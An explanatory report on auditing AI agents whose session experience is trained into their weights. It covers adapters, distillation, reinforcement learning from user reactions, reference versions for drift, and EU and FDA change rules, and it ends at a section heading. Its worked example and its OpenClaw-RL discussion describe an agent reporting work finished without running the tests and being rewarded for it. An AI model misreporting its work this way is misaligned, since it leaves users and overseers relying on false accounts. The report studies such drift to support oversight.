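# Auditing what an AI agent learned when its experience is trained into its weights

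## How an agent's experience is written into its weights

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. An AI agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes an action, such as a command to search the web or run a program. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes its next action.

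Doing a job, even a thousand times, does not by itself change an agent's weights. Some operators now periodically retrain the model on its session records, which are stored logs of its past work, including messages, tool calls, results and feedback. Consolidation means training a model on these records so that what it learns from them persists in its weights. Each round of consolidation is called an update.

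If an agent keeps a note in a file that reads "skip the slow tests", a reviewer can find the note and delete it. When the same lesson is trained into the agent's weights, it is stored as a small shift in millions of numbers, possibly mixed with other shifts that nobody intended, and there is no text to find. An auditor has to detect that the agent's behaviour has changed, describe the change, find the records that caused it and undo it. How hard this is depends first on how the operator made the update.

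### Context, text memory and weights

A model's context is its input text at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. A lesson that exists only in the context disappears when the session ends. To keep lessons, many systems add a text memory, which is a store of written notes. Software copies some of these notes into the context of later sessions. The guide *Claude Managed Agents* says that in Anthropic's hosting service for agents, each session starts fresh by default, and a memory store is a collection of text documents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions, picks out recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the store. Developers can let it change the memories automatically or review the changes first.

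Text of this kind can change an agent's behaviour a good deal. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished.

Products on the market in late 2026 differ on this point:

- Cursor, the maker of a code editor, retrains the weights of its Composer model on users' reactions, as often as every five hours by the account of Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026.
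- Anthropic's dreaming works on text memory. The announcement describes changes to stored memories and none to weights.
- Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, covers both. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes an optimizer that uses logs from live use to propose changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. In November 2026 the optimizer and the training options were still previews.

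To change the weights, an operator fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning every weight is expensive, so many operators train an adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

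$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The adapter's rank, $r$, limits how many independent directions of change it can hold. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

After training, the operator can keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file and switch them off to restore the old model exactly. The operator can also merge them by carrying out the addition and storing only the sum. A merged model is simpler to run, but an auditor cannot tell from its weights alone which part is old and which is new. The auditor needs a copy of the earlier version to recover the weight difference, which is the weights after the update minus the weights before it.

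### Distilling written lessons into weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For consolidation, the teacher and student can start as the same model, but only the teacher's context contains written lessons from past sessions. If training succeeds, the student acts as though the lessons were in its context too.

*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an operator trains an agent's experience into its weights several times in a row. One round goes as follows.

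1. The current model works through a set of tasks, and software stores each session record.
2. A language model summarises the records into short written lessons, the experience pool.
3. The current model, with lessons from the pool in its context, serves as the teacher.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities without the lessons come close to the teacher's with them.
5. The updated model starts the next round and produces new records.

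Step 4 needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, a sum over all possible outputs $a$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as they part. Chen and colleagues compared two losses, quantities that training makes as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{teacher}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \parallel q_1) + \dots + D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \parallel q_T)\big]$$

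$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{student}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_1 \parallel p_1) + \dots + D_{\text{KL}}(q_T \parallel p_T)\big]$$

$S$ is the record of one session with $T$ steps, $S \sim \text{teacher}$ means the teacher carried out the session, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such sessions. At step $t$, $p_t$ is the teacher's probability distribution over what to write next, given the session so far and the lessons. The student's distribution, $q_t$, is given only the session so far. Training changes the student's weights, which changes every $q_t$.

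Suppose a coding agent can only run the tests or report that it has finished at some step. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The off-policy term is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.55. The on-policy term, which swaps the teacher's and student's probabilities in this formula, is 0.75. Both terms fall to zero when the student's probability of running the tests also reaches 0.9.

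A larger difference is whose sessions the training uses, which the subscript of $\mathbb{E}$ shows. In off-policy distillation, the teacher carries out whole sessions with access to the lessons, and Chen and colleagues kept only the successful ones. In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the sessions and the teacher supplies only better probabilities at each step, including steps after the student has made a mistake. The student's sessions can also become very long. After a single on-policy weight update, they averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for the teacher and 2.5 for the original model.

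### What repeated rounds do

Chen and colleagues ran three rounds with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents answered research questions using five tools, including web search and a Python interpreter, and trained on a pool of 15,000 questions. The researchers tested them on WebWalkerQA, which resembles the training questions, and on two benchmarks that do not, GAIA and BrowseComp-ZH. In most runs a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, wrote the lessons, but in others Qwen3-4B wrote its own.

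The experiments also varied how the teacher receives lessons. Under "global injection", the teacher has one fixed set of lessons in its context for the whole session. Under "step-wise injection", a language model picks the lessons that suit the current step. The table gives the percentage of WebWalkerQA questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly without lessons in its context. Qwen3-4B scored 16.6% before training.

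| Author of the lessons | Injection | Distillation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | global | off-policy | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | step-wise | off-policy | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | global | off-policy | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | global | on-policy | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | step-wise | on-policy | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
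| DeepSeek-V4 | step-wise | off-policy | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |

Every variant improved on the original model in the first round, but by the third, two of the six had fallen below it. Chen and colleagues recommend the recipe in the bottom row. Its score also rose on GAIA, from 29.8% to 33.3%, while its on-policy counterpart fell from 28.8% to 25.6%. They credit off-policy distillation with the greater stability. That holds under step-wise injection, but under global injection the off-policy model ended lower than the on-policy one. In these runs, how the teacher received the lessons seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss.

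Part of the decline comes from models answering without searching. After the third round, the model trained with global injection answered without a search or any other tool call in 63.82% of cases, while the one trained with step-wise injection never did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of lessons, which includes advice about when to stop and answer. They argue that because the teacher has this advice in its context from the first step, when it should still be searching, the student learns to stop too early.

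The third row shows that checking an update by its headline score can miss damage. After round 2, the model's headline score rose to 31.0%, its best yet. With its lessons in the context, however, the same model scored only 14.1%, about half its predecessor's 28.1% in that condition. This drop matters because the model with its lessons in the context is the next round's teacher.

The content of the lessons also mattered. Chen and colleagues compared general principles with "instance-level" lessons, which keep the details of a particular session. Instance-level lessons improved performance in the first round, but performance then fell below that of the original model. In a sample of these lessons, 74.4% contained specific web addresses or domains, 57.3% contained concrete numbers and 93.9% contained names or phrases tied to one query. Only 3.7% contained anything like a reusable strategy, compared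 with 84.0% of the principles. A company that distils such lessons from its agents' work may be training customers' names and internal addresses into a model along with the skills it wants.

The evidence covers only three rounds, small models, and web research tasks. WebWalkerQA scores come from one attempt per question, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the fall from 31.0% to 12.8% is much larger.

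### Learning from users' reactions

Distillation needs someone or something to write the lessons. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written lessons. It scores the model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the scores from what happens after each action in ordinary use. Its system serves OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer. The model runs on a server, which receives each exchange as training data.

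After every action, a second model, the judge, is given the action and the reaction to it, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. It votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority becomes the score. For example, a passing test counts in the action's favour, and a repeated question counts against it. The judge also checks whether the reaction contains a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first", and if so summarises it as a short hint. A reaction like "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score.

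Scores and hints enter one loss for each token $i$ of the response:

$$L_i = \lambda_1 G_i + \lambda_2 H_i$$

The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance and are both 1 by default. $G_i$ is a common reinforcement learning loss, GRPO, which raises or lowers the probability of the whole response according to its score and caps how far one update can go. $H_i$ is an on-policy distillation loss, with the same model as teacher but with the hint added to its input. For each of the student's few most probable tokens $v$, the system computes

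$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\, -C,\, +C\big)$$

where $\pi_T(v)$ is the token's probability with the hint, $\pi_{\text{old}}(v)$ its probability without, and $w_v$ the student's own probability for $v$, rescaled so that the chosen few add up to 1. If $A_v$ is positive, training makes the token more likely. The clip limits the gap to $C$, which was 1 in the tests with personal agents, so no token counts as more than about 2.7 times too rare or too common. Without such a limit a bad hint can throw the training off course.

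Wang and colleagues tested this on three users simulated by a language model: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The users never stated their preferences in the opening message. The agent's model trained after every 16 samples, and a preference counted as learned once the first reply met it in three sessions in a row. When all three users shared one model, learning a preference took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that stored what they had learned as text.

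The advantage of weight updates over text depended on users sharing a model. When each user had a separate model, weight updates averaged 15.0 sessions and both text systems averaged 15.1, and the text systems were faster for the student. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' aims overlap, so progress on one helps the others. If so, sharing a model could also spread one user's unwanted habits to everyone else who uses it.

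The score also measures the user's reaction rather than the quality of the work. If a coding agent reports success without running the tests and the user thanks it, the judge is likely to vote +1. Unless a later message corrects the false report, training makes such reports more likely.

### The "Sleep" scheme

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternating between periods of use and periods in which the model takes in no outside data and trains on text it generates. The scheme addresses catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when training overwrites the weights behind them. It assumes a network whose blocks change at different rates. Fast blocks take in new material often but soon lose it, while slow blocks keep it longer.

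The first stage moves knowledge from a fast block to the next slower one, just before the fast block is due to change. The system computes the fast block's new weights without applying them, then adds a new pair of low-rank matrices, much like a LoRA adapter, to the slower block. The teacher is the model before the change, and the student is the model with the new weights and the added matrices. Training adjusts only the added matrices, so the rest of the slower block doesn't change. Finally, the system applies the fast block's new weights and clears the low-rank matrices that the fast block accumulated in earlier rounds.

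Behrouz and colleagues call the training objective Knowledge Seeding. In slightly simplified notation, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\, r(y) - \alpha\, D(\text{teacher} \parallel \text{student})(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is text that the student generates, $D$ is a divergence between the two models' probabilities, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The reward $r$ comes from an exercise in imitation. The student has the opening of a text by the teacher as its input and has to continue it. It earns reward if a separate model judges the meaning to be the same and if few single-character or single-token edits would turn one text into the other. Behrouz and colleagues added this part because students trained on the divergence alone had the knowledge but used it poorly.

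The second stage is also called dreaming, but unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, it changes the model's weights. The model writes a batch of synthetic training texts from given material. While the model writes, the system switches on randomly chosen parts of the network to vary the texts. The system then keeps the texts expected to change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. A text earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better on a test task than the model did before fine-tuning, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on these rewards trains the model to write texts that improve it.

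In experiments with two Llama models of about 3 and 8 billion weights, the first stage alone was better than the rival methods at learning new text categories in sequence on three datasets. Adding levels of consolidation also improved results on questions about long documents. New long-term knowledge goes into a small, known set of matrices, which helps an auditor. But the model generated the text that this knowledge was learned from, so an auditor who asks which session a habit came from has to trace it through synthetic text that no user wrote or read.

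### Adapters as a form of memory

Some researchers replace text memory with adapters. *Parameters as Agentic Memory* describes a system that cuts a dialogue history into overlapping windows, rewrites each from several angles and fine-tunes LoRA adapters on the results. On LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory of long conversations, the system did better than those that look up stored text.

In *PEAM*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft agent with separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat. Updating one adapter cannot alter the others. Each adapter trains on successful attempts and on pairs of a failed attempt and its later correction, with a loss that raises the probability of the correction relative to the failure. The timing of updates also depends on the agent's failures. For each skill, a statistical test compares the failure rate in the last ten attempts with the rate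 in ten earlier ones. An update follows if the test value is above 1.64 and the skill ranks in the upper half on a score for usefulness and stability. A rise from two failures to six, for example, gives a test value of 1.83.

On 11 long tasks with three runs each, this agent succeeded in 69.7% of runs, compared with 54.5% for Voyager, an agent that looks up skills in a stored library. It used 4,600 tokens per task, while Voyager used 31,200, and this saving is the main practical argument for putting memory in weights. A variant with one shared adapter succeeded in only 48.5% of runs. The samples are small, though, with 23 successes in 33 runs for the agent and 18 for Voyager. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018, but an exact two-sided paired test on a gap of five successes cannot give a p-value below 0.06.

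### An invented coding agent

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs and adds small features for its engineers. Every night the company trains one rank-16 adapter on the day's 400 session records and merges it into the agent's weights. The next morning the engineers work with the new version.

The company fully audited the model thirty nights ago, when it was at version 0. It is now at version 30, and 30 updates and 30 × 400 = 12,000 session records separate the two. Version 0 usually ran the tests before it reported a task as finished. An engineer now notices that version 30 reports tasks as finished without running the tests.

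Several of the mechanisms above could have produced the fault. Users may have thanked the agent for quick reports, so a judge scored those reports well. A lesson about wrapping up promptly may have reached the teacher at the wrong step, as in the premature answers Chen and colleagues found. Or one early update may have made the habit slightly more common, so each night's records gave the next update more examples of it.

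The weights alone do not settle the matter. For any one weight matrix, the difference between the two versions is the sum of 30 merged adapters:

$$W_{30} - W_0 = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_{30}A_{30}$$

Each product has rank at most 16, so the sum can have rank up to 480. An auditor who has only versions 0 and 30 can compute this sum exactly but cannot split it into its 30 parts, because many different sets of adapters add up to the same total.

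## What counts as a change, and against which version it is measured

The engineer who says version 30 skips the tests is comparing it with their memory of an earlier version. An auditor needs to be more exact and specify which situations, actions and earlier version to compare.

An agent's software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same version can run the tests once and skip them the next time in an identical situation. This variation occurs without any change to the model, whereas an update changes the probabilities themselves. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) writes a system's output as a draw from $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is the system's internal state, including its weights, its stored memories and the session so far. To find out what an update did, an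 auditor swaps the weights and keeps the rest of $z$, the tools and the sampling settings the same. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the effect of a new note in the text memory for an effect of training.

Behavioural change is a difference in the distribution of actions over a stated set of situations. Let $S$ be the set, $w(x)$ the share of situation $x$ in it, and $p_u(a \mid x)$ the probability that version $u$ takes action $a$ in that situation. One measure of the change between versions $u$ and $v$ is

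$$C_S(u,v) = \sum_{x \in S} w(x) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|p_u(a \mid x) - p_v(a \mid x)\big|$$

The inner half-sum is the total variation distance. It is 0 when both versions give every action the same probability and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability under both. Halving the sum keeps probability that moves from one action to another from being counted twice.

Suppose version 0 of the invented coding agent runs the tests before 90% of its reports on bug fixes and 90% of its reports on new features. Another version does so for 80% of bug fixes and 100% of new features. If $S$ contains equal numbers of each, the two changes cancel out and both versions have an overall rate of 90%, but $C_S$ is 0.10.

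The result also depends on the set of tasks $S$ and on how the auditor groups actions. If every task in $S$ has a quick test suite, a version of the agent that skips only slow tests will look unchanged. If the auditor treats reports with different wording as different actions, almost any update will count as a change in behaviour, but few will if the auditor records only whether the agent ran the tests.

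### Changed weights, lost abilities and new habits

The size of a weight difference is a poor guide to the size of a behavioural change. Swapping two units in one layer of a network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes thousands of stored numbers but leaves every output the same. A more ordinary case is an agent whose software always takes the most probable action. If the probability of running the tests falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the agent still runs them every time. Once it falls below the probability of skipping them, the agent skips them every time in that situation.

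Forgetting, the loss of old abilities, is a narrower idea than behavioural change. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). If Version 30 can still run the tests when an engineer tells it to, it has forgotten nothing and only its propensity has changed, so a benchmark of coding ability would show no loss.

An auditor also has to know which changes the operator wanted. The brief, a written statement of what an update is supposed to change, gives the starting point:

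- An intended change is one the brief asks for, such as using the company's new logging library.
- A permitted change is one the operator did not ask for but accepted in advance, up to a limit. Slightly longer reports might qualify.
- An unrequested change is any other change, harmful or not.

Training often produces changes that developers did not ask for. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and the model began to mention goblins more often. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave much more widely. Some side effects are welcome. For example, adding computer code to a model's original training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. An auditor still has reason to examine welcome effects, because nobody predicted them or has tested how far they extend.

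### Small steps from a moving reference

A limit on permitted change needs a reference version. Suppose the company compares each new version of the coding agent with the previous night's, on a fixed set of tasks. It accepts the new version if the test-running rate differs by no more than 0.5 percentage points. If the rate falls by exactly 0.5 points every night, all 30 comparisons pass, and the total is

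$$30 \times 0.5 = 15 \text{ points}$$

The share of reports with tests has fallen from 90% to 75%. If each of the 400 daily sessions ends in one report, the number without tests has risen from 40 a day to 100.

Fifteen points is the worst case. If the rate moved up or down by 0.5 points at random each night, after 30 nights it would typically be about 0.5 × √30 = 2.7 points from where it started. A drift close to 15 points suggests a steady push in one direction, for example because each night's records contain more of the habit than the last.

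Now suppose the company compares every new version with version 0, the audited version, and allows a difference of 2 points. Version 4, at 88%, just passes, and version 5, at 87.5%, fails. To get the same protection from nightly comparisons alone, the company would have to cut the nightly tolerance to 2/30, or about 0.07 points, which is too small for any affordable nightly test to detect.

The audited version must stay the reference until the next full audit. If passing the nightly test were enough to replace it, it would just be the previous version under another name. But a comparison with version 0 leaves gaps of its own. Say the agent learns by night 10 to check software licences in 80% of relevant tasks, up from 20%, and is back at 20% by night 30. Versions 0 and 30 now look the same on this point, although the agent has lost a useful habit. Each possible reference answers a different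 question:

| Reference version | Question | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | What did the last update do? | Slow drift over many updates |
| Audited version | Does the agent still behave as it did when the auditor approved it? | Gains made and lost since the audit |
| Version just after training on a skill | Has the agent forgotten that skill? | Damage done before or during that training |
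| Best earlier version | How far is the agent below its best? | Little, but it exaggerates losses, because a best score is partly luck |

### Driving planners that got worse without forgetting

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters in practice. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, evaluates planners for self-driving cars rather than language agents. A planner takes a description of the road and traffic and produces a path for the car. The two planners in the study, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, have about 2 million and 6 million weights, far fewer than a language model.

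Each planner began as a "deployed version", which stood for the one in service. For PlanTF, the researchers trained this version themselves. They then updated it on seven groups of real driving records, one group at a time, which gave seven successive versions. There were four training methods:

- changing all the weights;
- training only small added layers, or adapters;
- training adapters while replaying stored examples from earlier groups;
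- training adapters while holding back changes that would interfere with earlier groups.

Each method ran twice with the groups in one order, using different random seeds, and once with them in the reverse order, for a total of 12 runs per planner.

The researchers tested the versions in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path from a recorded moment, and the error is the average distance in metres between this path and the recorded driver's. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions for 20 seconds, so an early mistake changes what the planner faces next. The main closed-loop test had 56 scenarios, eight from each group, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

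Let $Q(i,j)$ be the score after update $i$ on the group of records used in update $j$, with higher scores better, and let $Q(0,j)$ be the deployed version's score on that group. A common measure of forgetting is backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\big[Q(7,j) - Q(j,j)\big]$$

It compares the final version's score on each group with the score just after training on that group. The sum stops at six because no later update could have damaged the seventh group. The change from the deployed version has a different reference:

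$$\Delta_{\text{fin}} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\big[Q(7,j) - Q(0,j)\big]$$

To connect the two, Li and colleagues also calculate how far each group's score had moved by the time the planner finished training on it:

$$\Delta_{\text{end}} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\big[Q(j,j) - Q(0,j)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $Q(j,j)$ inside the formula for $\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{fin}} = \Delta_{\text{end}} + \frac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

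Backward transfer leaves out $\Delta_{\text{end}}$. Suppose the deployed planner scores 0.60 on a group, and the score falls to 0.45 by the end of training on that group and stays there. The group adds nothing to backward transfer, even though the new planner scores 0.15 lower on it than the deployed one.

PlanTF showed a similar pattern. Its deployed version had a closed-loop score of 0.528. Across the 12 runs, backward transfer averaged −0.007 (95% interval −0.096 to +0.086), so there was no detectable forgetting. Yet the final versions scored on average 0.135 below the deployed version (interval −0.228 to −0.047). Almost all of that loss was in $\Delta_{\text{end}}$, at −0.130.

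In the series that the researchers examined most closely, the first update accounted for between 44% and 93% of the loss in $\Delta_{\text{end}}$, depending on the training method. When they measured from version 1 instead of the deployed version, they detected no closed-loop change for any of the four methods. An auditor who starts one version late can therefore miss most of the damage.

A comparison with the previous version can mislead in the opposite direction. In one run with adapters, the last update raised PlanTF's score by 0.179. The new version would have passed a release rule based only on the latest step, but it still scored 0.150 below the deployed version.

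The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of reference. The final PlanTF version beat the deployed version in 6 of 12 runs in open loop, but scored lower in all 12 in closed loop. Li and colleagues calculate that a release rule based on either of two open-loop errors would have approved six of the runs. Open-loop error ranked the PlanTF runs in much the same order as the closed-loop score did, and it exposed the runs in which Diffusion Planner collapsed, but it could not show whether a new version was better than the deployed one.

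For a coding agent, an open-loop test would stop an old session at some step and compare the next action each of two versions chooses. A closed-loop test would let each version finish the task. Small differences per step can add up to large differences in the finished work. If two versions choose the same action with probability 0.95 at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout a 20-step session only 36% of the time.

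Averages can also hide which cases changed. A pass-to-fail case is a test that the reference version passed and the updated version fails. In ContinualDrive, a planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays within the drivable area, keeps to the right direction and makes enough progress. The deployed PlanTF passed 32 of 56 scenarios, so over 12 runs the updates could have lost 384 passes and repaired 288 failures. They turned 146 of those passes (38%) into failures and 56 of those failures (19%) into passes.

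Backward transfer averaged nearly zero, but many individual cases changed. Of 576 comparisons, 116 went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. An operator therefore needs to know how many cases change when training is repeated on the same data before attributing changes to the new data.

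Li and colleagues say their reversals show that such disagreements exist, but do not estimate how common they are. The study used two small planners, and a set of 56 scenarios can detect only large differences. On a set of 630 scenarios, every final version they tested scored below the deployed one, including two that had shown no detectable change on the smaller set. The rates of loss may not apply to coding agents, but the relation between the three formulas holds for any model updated in steps.

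### Testing a series of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluations should cover the whole path a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Testing before release relies on one version to predict what every user will meet later. This is less reliable when an agent learns from its work, and if each user's copy learns separately, the copies also become different from one another. Filters and monitors that developers tune on the released version may likewise miss a kind of failure that appears later.

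In one case in ContinualDrive, testing only the final version would have missed a serious fault. One group of driving records, labelled "stationary", badly damaged Diffusion Planner when it was trained with adapters and no replay. When this group came fourth, it added 9.90 metres to the average open-loop error on the other six groups, but the next update undid the damage. The final version scored only 0.046 below one trained with replay. When the same group came last, the gap was 0.510. The coding agent's engineers work with every nightly version, so a fault present in only one version still affects a day of work.

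A full test after every update would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose instead that evaluators put copies of a system through long simulated histories before release. In some histories the evaluators choose every input, and in others simulated users react to what the system does. The evaluators pause the learning at intervals and measure capabilities and propensities. The results show which behaviours the system can reach and how often it reaches them. They are also training data for a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will behave after its next experiences.

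Cost is a strong objection to this plan. To simulate 100 possible histories of the coding agent, each 30 nights long with 400 sessions a night, the company would need 1.2 million sessions and 3,000 training runs, 100 times what the agent's real month required. Testing the real versions would be cheaper, because the company's engineers share one model and there are only 30 versions of it a month. If 200 engineers each had their own adapter, there would be 6,000 versions a month to test, and forecasts would become much more attractive.

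Simulated histories may also fail to represent real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two possibilities from the theory of dynamical systems. Tiny differences in experience might grow until long-range forecasts become useless, as with the weather. Or a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, and every simulated history might end in a harmless one even though some unusual sequence of inputs would lead to a harmful one. Running more simulations could not rule out this danger, though a single bad history would prove that it exists.

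The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no experiments. The one existing forecaster it cites predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context, not after its weights change. The paper's suggestions for designing learning systems are easier to adopt now. A developer can limit how much experience a system absorbs before someone checks it, and can pause or reverse learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. For an operator with one shared model, the most practical course is to keep every version and test each against the audited one.

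### Changes that need new approval

Regulators face the same choice of reference version, because they approve a product at one moment and people use it for years. Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that an audit before release cannot cover capabilities that a model gains later through use. The European Union and the United States both have rules for products that change after approval, but neither set covers every AI agent.

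The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but a tool that only fixes bugs probably would not.

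Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. This summary of the definition comes from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

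The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Paragraph 4 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at that time. The recital is also stricter in calling for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition of a substantial modification applies when compliance "is affected".

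These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning systems.

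It also kept a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For an agent that retrains every night, whether the high-risk duties apply could therefore depend on what counts as a significant change in design.

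It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a change that requires a new assessment. CERRE gives the example of a company that periodically retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy for different demographic groups may shift. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. CERRE suggests that the guidelines should include fine-tuning, distillation and even unlearning among the changes that may alter a system's risks. If the Commission agrees, removing an unwanted behaviour from a model's weights could itself require a new assessment.

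The EU measures change against the initial assessment, which is closer to the coding agent's version 0 than to last night's version. CERRE says that even planned learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. On that reading, the rule would still apply to 30 small updates that together cross a limit. However, the provider has some influence over those limits, because it decides at the start how broadly to describe future changes. It is harder to apply this approach to general-purpose systems, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

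The rule also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they get worse afterwards. A planned update recalibrates the risk ratings. The second system uses these ratings to set its alarm thresholds, so it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI. Since December 2022 the law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan. Under *21 U.S.C. § 360e-4 Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices*, an approved device needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with its approved plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the idea to AI software.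 The National Law Review dates the initial guidance to 4 December 2024 and the current version to 18 August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

The American statute also settles which version serves as the reference when a new device is compared with an existing one. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. The U.S. Code allows a plan for such a device only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. If a device changed under a plan is later used as the predicate for another device, the comparison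 must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This prevents a maker from gradually shifting the standard of comparison through a series of planned updates.

If the invented agent were a medical device, its maker could submit a plan for nightly retraining on the same kinds of task, with a fixed test set and a minimum test-running rate of 88%. Versions 1 to 4 would stay within the plan, but version 5, at 87.5%, would fall below the minimum, so the maker would have to keep version 4 in service or seek approval for the change.

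## Detecting change with repeated behavioural tests

The 88% limit in the last example assumes that the company knows how often each version runs the tests, but the company has to estimate that rate from a sample. If the true rate is 88%, an estimate from 400 runs has a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points either way, so the company cannot tell version 4 (88%) from version 5 (87.5%) with one night of testing.

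Behavioural tests require running the agent but not access to its weights. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, this makes them the dominant way to look for changes in behaviour. The changes they can detect depend on the number of runs, the choice of cases, and whether the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

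### Building a regression suite

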